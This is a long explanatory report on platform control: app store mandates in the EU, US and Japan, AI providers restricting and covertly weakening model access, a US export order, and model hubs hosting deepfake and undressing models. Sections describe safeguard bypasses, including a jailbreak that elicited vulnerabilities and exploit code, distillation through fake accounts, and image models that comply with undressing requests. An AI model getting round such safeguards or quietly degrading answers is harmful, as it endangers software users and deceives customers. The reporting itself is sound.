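Small companies told the Commission that it costs them a lot to work out what they're entitled to and ask for it. Gatekeepers replied that regulators overestimate how many companies want interoperability. The record on messaging partly supports the gatekeepers. Meta has had to let other services exchange messages with WhatsApp since March 2024, and the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. Several established services have expressed interest but have not connected.

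Apple says these requirements deprive users of features. When it attacked the DMA in September 2025, it listed features it was holding back in the EU, including iPhone Mirroring, which shows and controls the phone from a Mac, and live translation through AirPods. Apple argued that it would have to open each feature to rival devices from the start and hadn't found a safe way to do so. Live translation reached European AirPods in December 2025, about three months after it launched elsewhere. That was a real but modest delay, but iPhone Mirroring had by then been missing for more than a year. Apple is also asking the EU to repeal the law, so we can't tell from outside how much of a delay comes from engineering and how much from bargaining.

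### Epic's two cases in America

In the United States, judges issued the orders after Epic Games sued. In the case against Apple, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims in 2021 but ordered Apple to stop banning links to other ways to pay. Apple lifted the ban in January 2024 and charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through the links, or 12 percent for small developers.

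On a $10 purchase inside the app, Apple took $3 and the developer kept $7. If the customer followed a link and paid on the website, Apple took $2.70 and the developer also had to pay a card processor. At the 3 percent Apple charged for handling payments in the EU, that would be another 30 cents, leaving the developer with the same $7. The customer also had to go through a warning screen and leave the app. The analyst Evans had imagined Apple doing almost exactly this in Europe.

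By May 2024, only 34 of the roughly 136,000 developers in the store had applied to use links. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt for deliberately evading her order and banned any commission on purchases made through links. Within about a week Spotify was showing prices in its American iPhone app, and Amazon's Kindle app had a button that opened its bookshop in a browser. Links had been legal for over a year, but the ruling removed the fee and reduced Apple's control over how they looked.

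An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but was willing to let Apple charge some commission, and in August 2026 Apple proposed 15 percent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear Apple's appeal. Apple argues that charging a commission can't be contempt because the 2021 order didn't mention commissions, and that the order shouldn't protect every other developer because only Epic sued, according to reports collected in Tsai's *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (2026).

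The court will hear the case on 11 January 2027. For now, Apple charges nothing on American link purchases (Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026)). Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft have backed the contempt ruling (Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026)). If Apple wins its first argument, it could go back to charging 27 percent. A ruling on that point would also matter for other platforms, because a judge can rarely predict every way a company might get around an order.

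Google lost more heavily. In 2023 a jury found that it had maintained an illegal monopoly on Android, and in October 2024 Judge James Donato issued an injunction that goes further than the EU's rules for the iPhone. It requires Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and let them offer Google Play's catalogue of apps.

The catalogue is meant to help new stores, which struggle to attract users because they have few apps, and struggle to attract developers because they have few users. With it, a new store can open with most of the apps users expect to find. Every American app on Google Play is available to the approved stores unless its developer opts out, according to Siddiqui (2026), *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*. Google also requires the stores to block malware and to provide ways to update and uninstall apps.

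In November 2025, Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would have dropped this part of the order, around the same time as they entered an $800 million partnership. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist, told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help rival stores overcome their disadvantage soon enough. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes her analysis. The companies withdrew the deal in July 2026, days before they were due to defend it, and Google began carrying rival stores on 22 July. Epic's lawsuit had produced rules that many other companies would rely on, but Epic had been willing to give them up in the settlement.

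Disputes over the details began at once. Epic complained that Google wanted to put rival stores on a separate page instead of showing them in search results (Law360's *Epic Says Google Wants To Hide Rival App Stores In Search*). In August the judge found "anti-competitive friction" in the steps users had to take to install rival stores. He gave Google one week to remove the extra taps and warning screens, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*.

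The order has been in effect for less than five months, so it's too soon to know whether people will use the stores. The commentator John Gruber guessed that the big app developers would all opt out, except perhaps for games. If he's right, the stores will lack the apps that would draw people in. The order's effect will also be hard to measure, because Google cut its commissions in June, a month before the stores arrived, and its new identity checks for developers start to apply in America in January 2027. Any of the three could change where Americans get their apps.

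### Japan

Japan's smartphone software law took full effect on 18 December 2025. It covers many of the same subjects as the DMA, including other app stores, other payment systems and choice screens for browsers and search, but it gives Apple and Google more room to justify restrictions that protect security, privacy or children.

Apple opened Japanese iPhones to other app stores the day before the deadline, but it allows apps to be installed from websites only in the EU. According to the marketing firm Phiture, Apple's October terms brought the EU into line with what it already offered in Japan and Brazil. Apple therefore charged a commission on sales in Japan from the start and never charged the per-install fee there. Epic had promised to bring its game Fortnite back to Japanese iPhones, but at first it refused because it thought the new fees were still too high.

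The law hasn't completed its first year, and there are no good public figures on how many Japanese users have installed an alternative app store. When there are, a comparison with Europe should be useful, because Japanese stores haven't faced the old fee and warnings that European stores had to cope with for their first year or more. If Japanese stores still attract few people, Apple's terms would seem to explain less of the low uptake, and satisfaction with the App Store more.

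### Did lower commissions reach customers?

Many developers have said they would charge less if Apple took a smaller commission. Apple paid the consulting firm Analysis Group to test this, and Choi, a vice president there, used Apple's sales records to compare developers' prices in the three months before and after they joined the optional EU terms. The data cover developers who joined between March and September 2024, with about 21,000 products and €403 million of sales.

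Commissions typically fell by 10 percentage points, and developers saved €20.1 million in those three months. Prices stayed the same in 86 percent of cases, rose in 5 percent and fell in 9 percent, and the median price cut was only 2.5 percent. One dating app charged €11.76 for a subscription before and after the commission cut, and its developer kept the extra €1.18.

Even the price cuts may have had little to do with commissions, since developers change prices for many reasons. Choi compared the developers who joined in September 2024 with the same developers a year earlier, when their fees had not changed. They cut 4 percent of prices in the earlier period and 7 percent after joining, so the estimated effect is only 3 percentage points. Results were similar for the earliest groups, whose prices she could follow for eight months. She also found that 86 percent of the savings went to developers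 based outside the EU.

Apple told MacRumors that the results were further evidence that the DMA wasn't benefiting consumers (*EU's Digital Markets Act Failed to Lower App Store Prices* (2025)). Critics disputed Apple's interpretation more than the figures. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, noted that Apple had first given the study to selected news outlets. Tsai, in *Apple-Funded Study on EU Alternative App Store Business Terms*, quotes a critic who argued that the €20 million saved matters far more to many small developers than to Apple, and who called the sum noteworthy against €403 million of sales. That sales figure includes the months before the cut, so the savings were a larger share of sales after it, about a tenth.

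There's also a simple economic reason to expect what Choi found. Suppose a developer can sell a pack of virtual coins to 1,000 people at €10 or to 1,050 people at €9, and an extra pack costs nothing to make. With a 30 percent commission, the developer keeps €7,000 at the higher price and €6,615 at the lower one. With a 20 percent commission, the developer keeps €8,000 or €7,560, so the higher price is still more profitable. Because the commission takes the same fraction of revenue at any price, cutting it raises the developer's income without changing the most profitable price.

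This reasoning fails when each sale costs the developer something. A music service that owes record companies a fixed sum per subscriber might lose money on a cheap subscription at 30 percent and make money on it at 20, which would give it a reason to lower its price. But the five biggest sellers in Choi's data were a dating app, a social network and three games, which have very low costs per sale. Her results are good evidence that a lower commission doesn't quickly make dating apps and games cheaper, but much weaker evidence about music or ebooks, which have drawn the loudest complaints. They also fit poorly with the British tribunal's assumption that developers had passed half of Apple's overcharge on to customers, though that case covered many years and Choi's study covers months.

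The study is narrower than Apple's use of it suggests. Choi looked only at prices inside the App Store, and only at developers who had chosen the new terms. She didn't look at prices on websites or in rival stores, which is where the lawmakers behind the DMA hoped competition would come from. She also couldn't see what developers did with the money. If they made more apps or better ones, customers could benefit without any price falling, but nobody has yet measured whether developers did this.

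### What decided whether a mandate worked

The European Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026 and found it "fit for purpose", with no need for amendment. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) credits the law with new app stores and more visible browsers, and argues that ordinary competition cases would have taken longer and cost more. However, the Commission was assessing its own work, and most of its evidence consists of examples and companies' reports. Of the seven investigations it had opened into possible breaches, two had ended in fines, one had ended in changes by Apple, and four were unfinished. *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, points out that Apple still controls which apps iPhones can run.

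Similar permissions had very different results, and fees made the clearest difference. American developers had the right to link to their websites for 15 months, but almost nobody used it because Apple charged as much as the right was worth. Once the fee was zero, large companies used it within days. Fees were also a problem for rival app stores in Europe, since any popular free app that joined one risked a large bill. If a rule requires access but lets the owner set the price, the owner can still effectively refuse access by charging too much.

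Warning screens and extra steps can do nearly as much damage, and regulators find them harder to judge because some warnings are legitimate. The Epic figures suggest a practical test, which is how many people give up after deciding to install something. Regulators could require gatekeepers to report that number, but they would still need to find out why people stopped, because some warnings protect people from scams.

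Default settings had less effect than fees or warnings when the law only asked people to choose once. The choice screens brought small browsers new users, but nothing published suggests that they weakened Safari's dominance on the iPhone. The American order makes stronger use of defaults by including every developer's apps in rival stores unless the developer objects. If most developers don't object, rival stores will have apps to offer, and the inertia that usually helps the gatekeeper will help its competitors.

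Deadlines worked mainly when someone checked compliance. Apple nominally met the DMA's first deadline in March 2024, but it took 16 months to simplify the installation steps and 31 months to drop the per-install fee. It made each change after the Commission had issued formal findings. Judge Donato found fault with Google's screens three weeks after the rival stores arrived and gave it a week to fix them. He has also asked for monthly reports during the injunction's three-year term, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. The Commission was slower, but it has seven gatekeepers to supervise, each with a long list of duties, while he has one company and one order. It also spent much of its time working out what the law required, which he had already settled for Google.

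## How AI providers have used their control

AI providers have so far decided mostly by themselves whom to serve, at what price and how well, much as Apple and Google once did with their app stores. Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic, but that doesn't show OpenAI and Google use their control less. The limit that drew the most criticism in 2026 became known because Anthropic described it in one of its own documents, and customers would have had trouble detecting it themselves.

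### Customers who compete with their supplier

Windsurf makes an AI coding program, and Claude was one of the models it recommended to users. In early June 2025, days after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf complained that it had less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay for the capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

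Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power, which would explain why some customer had to lose access, but not why Windsurf did. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also had no direct access to Claude 4 on the day it came out, while the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

Windsurf could still buy capacity from other companies hosting Claude, but not enough. It stopped offering the three models directly to free and trial users, let people connect their own Anthropic accounts instead, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Google hired Windsurf's founders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the company. By late July Anthropic had restored direct access, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic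 pact* (2025). A Windsurf executive told TechTalks that getting Claude back had been users' top request, but that usage hadn't dropped significantly without it.

If that's right, being able to offer other models protected Windsurf fairly well, though a company that has just been sold has reason to play down its losses. The effect on other startups may be bigger. A startup that relies on Claude now has to consider that it could lose access if a competitor of Anthropic shows interest in buying it, even before a sale goes through, and that risk might deter buyers.

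Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had complained that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code ahead of the release of GPT-5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI said that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and, as The American Bazaar reported, called the decision disappointing. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

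Benchmarking a rival's model is hard to separate from building a competing one. If OpenAI finds that Claude is better at fixing a certain kind of bug, the obvious next step is to train GPT on bugs of that kind. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, decides which of the two OpenAI is doing.

Read literally, the ban on competing products would cover many ordinary customers, because Anthropic sells more and more products of its own. Anthropic hasn't applied the clause that widely: Cursor competes with Claude Code and still seems to have had Claude 4 on the first day. But in April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which competes with its partner Figma, a design company. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said that Anthropic hadn't been consistently open with his company, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Several startup founders concluded that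 Anthropic might enter their markets too, and began looking seriously at cheaper open-weight models. iPhone developers whose apps Apple copied had much the same grievance, but they couldn't switch suppliers.

### Customers under Chinese control

Anthropic also refuses customers because of who owns them. Its terms already barred use in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies avoided the ban by using subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to those subsidiaries. RTÉ reported that the rule covers a company wherever it operates if owners in the barred countries directly or indirectly hold more than 50 percent of it.

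Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force Chinese-owned companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude to build things that end up serving the military. Anthropic's rule was new in restricting sales by ownership instead of location. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's products were already unavailable there. The rule costs Anthropic sales, so it's harder to explain as a move against competitors than the Windsurf decision was.

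The ban has been hard to enforce. In July 2026, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on how companies got around it. ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Other companies bought Claude through Microsoft's cloud, using foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection and targeting "transfer stations", which pass on requests from China through accounts abroad.

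The week before, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It alleged that they had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so Anthropic can't find them just by looking for heavy users. It has to look for patterns across accounts, and honest customers who use a VPN or have complicated ownership may match some of them.

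This kind of control protects Anthropic's business as well as national security. A competitor that trains on Claude's answers avoids a great deal of research, whether or not it has military ties.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations, and Claude Fable 5, which has more restrictions, went to everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the main restrictions rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what people ask Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

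Anthropic disclosed another limit on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document in which it reports a new model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would give weaker help with developing frontier AI models, and the user wouldn't be told. The limit covered work such as building the systems that spread training over many computers, or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original. It listed three methods of weakening the answers:

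- changing the text of the request before the model processed it
- adding "steering vectors", which are patterns inserted into the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- applying a small set of extra trained weights that altered how the model performed

An engineer who asked why a training run kept failing might have received plausible advice that missed the fault, and concluded that the problem was just hard.

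Anthropic estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. These figures are small because they are calculated across all customers. If the affected organisations used Fable about as much as the average customer, the limit would have affected about 30 percent of their traffic (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers are probably heavy users, which lowers the share, but at ten times the average use it would still be 3 percent.

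Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Lambert was less critical of the visible filters, which he found frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views and within its rights (*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Interconnects).

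Anthropic backed down in about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its apology and explanation. Anthropic said people can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the safeguard has to cover a wide range of requests, which takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard can be much narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with few mistakes. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden limits with visible ones that week. In the apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests, with a notice each time. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they choose to have an older model answer instead. Anthropic warned that the visible safeguards might catch more innocent requests.

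The restriction remained, and people continued to argue about its purpose. In its *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research. He argues that the frontier keeps advancing and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else grows.

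Anthropic's reason could be a good reply to Howard if its safeguards are better than those of the companies it slows down. But the limit depended on the subject of a request, so a careful laboratory would have got the same weakened answers as a reckless one. The limit was therefore an imprecise safety measure and a fairly good way to hold back competitors, whatever Anthropic intended.

The secrecy also mattered because competition between AI providers protects customers only if they notice when the service gets worse. A developer whose app Apple rejects knows about it and can appeal, but a customer who gets a quietly weakened answer doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and may think the model is less capable than it is. Anthropic had already faced complaints earlier in 2026 over unannounced changes to Claude Code that developers said made it worse. OpenAI's router, which decides how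 much computing each GPT-5 question gets, creates a milder version of the same problem.

### Who gets the less restricted version

Anthropic itself chose the first users of its most powerful models. It began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies that defend or run critical software, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and let them upgrade to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic planned to add more partners "in consultation with the US government" and to let cybersecurity organisations apply "in a more systematic manner". This suggests that, until then, access depended largely on being approached by Anthropic or already known to it.

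A large software company with its own security team does more good with such a tool than most applicants would, because one of its fixes can protect millions of people. Access also gives it a head start over smaller companies. A volunteer who maintains little-known but widely used software may need the help more but is less likely to get access.

OpenAI's identity checks for security workers look more open to small players, but neither company has handed the choice to an outside body.

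At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. Anthropic planned to lift these limits for a small number of researchers at life science organisations, while keeping the limits on cybersecurity. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would be refused help. He has a point about the harm to research, since most questions about viruses come from people trying to cure something.

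Anthropic charged the favoured tier the same for Mythos 5 as it charged for Fable 5, $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $50 per million returned. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic rationed Fable 5 by price among ordinary subscribers. At launch it gave them two weeks' notice that they would have to buy credits to keep using the model from 23 June, and said it hoped to return Fable to the standard plans when it had enough computing power.

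Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement in September, when it again released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

### What the safeguards cost and what they stopped

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so comparing their test scores shows roughly how much performance an ordinary user loses because of the restrictions. The table gives each model's percentage scores on three programming tests in the June system card.

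| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks typed as text commands) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 kept 97 percent of Mythos 5's lead over the older model. On Terminal-Bench it kept only about 30 percent, because 20.9 percent of attempts triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its classifiers block all tasks of that kind.

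Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would activate in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is an average and does not measure how often they activate by mistake. Someone who writes marketing copy may never see a notice, while a system administrator could pay for the new model and often get the old one.

There is reasonable evidence that the dangers are real. In one exercise in the system card, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists, and all six teams used Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that the model can supply expertise that used to take years to acquire, and the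 same kind of help could be useful to someone designing a pathogen.

The safeguards also did well in testing. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that removes the safeguards across the board, and none found one. Fable 5 complied with none of another tester's harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of tests.

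These results show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but not how many attacks they have prevented. Apple's count of rejected apps has the same weakness. Reports of actual misuse are better evidence, such as those about the state-linked hackers whose accounts OpenAI closed in 2024 or the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. But in both cases, the company that decided to cut off the users was also the main source for what they had done.

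Anthropic attached another condition to its strongest models to catch misuse that stretches over many requests. It now keeps everything that business customers send to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a member of staff looks at it. Bu wrote that the change ended an option under which Anthropic had stored nothing, and that it worried customers with sensitive data. Some also feared that their records would help Anthropic build competing products. Anthropic's promise rules this out, but customers have no way to check that it is kept.

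### The order of June 2026

Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In June, the US government itself took control of access to the models.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from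 the Commerce Department. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) described it as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

The order's scope comes from American export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. An account may belong to a company whose software passes on questions from thousands of people. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models stayed available.

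When Apple removes an app for a government, the removal applies only in that country and often leaves installed copies working. In this case, one country's order stopped a product worldwide within hours because no customer had a copy.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude and is a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix any problems in it.

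Anthropic argued that this was ordinary defensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf, and they cover only what the Amazon report showed, not whether similar techniques would get more out of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

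Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after ordinary customers had lost access to it.

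Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending systems, so the order, which was meant to keep attackers out, probably left some defenders worse off.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account,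 the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale would give governments a better reason to act than the existence of a jailbreak, since Anthropic expects that no model can be free of them. However, companies that use the scale to rate flaws in their own products would have an interest in low scores.

Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but argued that this should happen under a law with a transparent and fair process, based on technical facts. The order of 12 June gave it no specific reasons to answer and took effect at once. Customers outside the United States had even less say, and have since had to consider that the US government can cut off a tool they depend on even if they and the provider have done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)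 advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their users.

The government may intervene next time without a public order. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. Amodei was less able to refuse by the end of June, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had seen how quickly the government could shut down its best product. If a provider quietly agrees to such a request, its customers may see only that a model has become unavailable or less helpful, and there would be no order to challenge.

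## What model hubs admit, remove and miss

A model hub has much less control over what it distributes than Anthropic has over Claude. Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, and others can download it without waiting for a reviewer. If Hugging Face later deletes the model, people who already have the file can upload it again.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, which are web apps that run models on its computers and that people use in a browser. It hosts more than a million of them. When it deletes a Space, the app stops working for everyone, so it's reasonable to expect more of Hugging Face here than with files that people run at home.

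### Content and tool at once

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studies how three sites decide what to host: Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, a hub for models that generate images. It opens with a case from 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for far-right hate. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the board, and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download or try out.

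Hugging Face had no content policy that covered Kilcher's model. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder for non-experts to run. Staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

The user was partly right. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they are tools that also contain content. Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it. Researchers found that GPT-J, the model Kilcher had started from, had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. If a model reproduces illegal material on a simple request, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed file that contains the material. Gorwa and Veale think a hub could be liable in the same way, typically if it fails to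 act after someone reports the problem.

A model can also produce things that were never in its training data, such as a real person's voice saying words they never said, or a profile that combines someone's work biography with old posts from a dating site. A moderator can see what's wrong with a photo by looking at it, but a model is a file of numbers, and the moderator usually has no access to the data behind it. The hub may therefore discover a problem only after the model is widely used. Even then, the same image editor might be used both to restore old family photographs and to make fake nudes.

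Gorwa and Veale found eleven model marketplaces in November 2023. Nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than what models produce and how people use them. Neither platform law nor AI law clearly covered the marketplaces, so they largely made their own rules.

Licensing is one way hubs moderate models. A developer can attach terms that forbid certain uses, and a hub can then remove a model for breaking a licence without judging its content. Gorwa and Veale call this creative but doubt that it's sustainable. Hubs also require users to accept conditions before downloading some models, and encourage developers to build in automatic filters, many of which Gorwa and Veale consider quite flawed. Hubs discuss their rules in public too, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan.

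Most of this relies on uploaders to cooperate. Someone who uploads a model to harass people won't choose a careful licence or add a filter, as a responsible developer would. App review doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill in this way.

### After Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models made to recreate real people's likenesses. Its users had made pornography of people without their consent, and its payment processors had pressured it. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models.

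Civitai had given uploaders short notice of the removals, and users organised to save what they could. Using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, the reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Most depicted female celebrities. The uploaders had given them bland names, so nobody could tell from a model's page whom it depicted.

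That is roughly a tenth of what Civitai deleted, although both figures are minimums. The rest may be on other sites or people's computers, or may have disappeared. The ban probably reduced casual use even where the files survived, because models that people could once find by searching for a celebrity's name became hard to find.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, but it doesn't explicitly forbid models of real people. The distinction makes some sense, since someone might want a model of Vladimir Putin, whom two of the re-uploaded models depicted, for satire. But Hugging Face could have considered where these models came from. Wagner and Cetinic's list included each file's digital fingerprint, a code that is the same for every exact copy, so Hugging Face could have automatically compared uploads with such a list, although this would miss altered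 copies.

Hugging Face did not reply to several requests for comment from 404 Media. A week later, another outlet asked about similar models of teenage celebrities, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they knew of. Transformer then sent Hugging Face the links.

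Relying on reports works badly when uploaders disguise what they post. Victims are unlikely to find a model with a meaningless name, and the people who know its purpose do not want to report it.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined thousands of model variants from just two sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexually explicit AI video comes disproportionately from a small number of models, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most of the variants. Decisions at those sites therefore affect much of the supply, but a ban by one works best if the others don't host the models it removes.

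### Image editors that undress people

The European nonprofit AI Forensics investigated Hugging Face's Spaces in June and July 2026. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only about 15 of the nearly 500 Spaces in the sample (3 percent) showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

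An app without a filter might still be harmless if its model refused harmful requests, so the researchers tested nine models that powered the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They used a plain six-word request, with no tricks, to ask each model to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

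The researchers then ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, but these only logged requests and returned an error message. Of the 1,081 distinct requests, 73 percent were sexual. Of these, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. Another 6.7 percent, about 50 requests, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognisable person, so ordinary people seem to be the main targets, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures were real.

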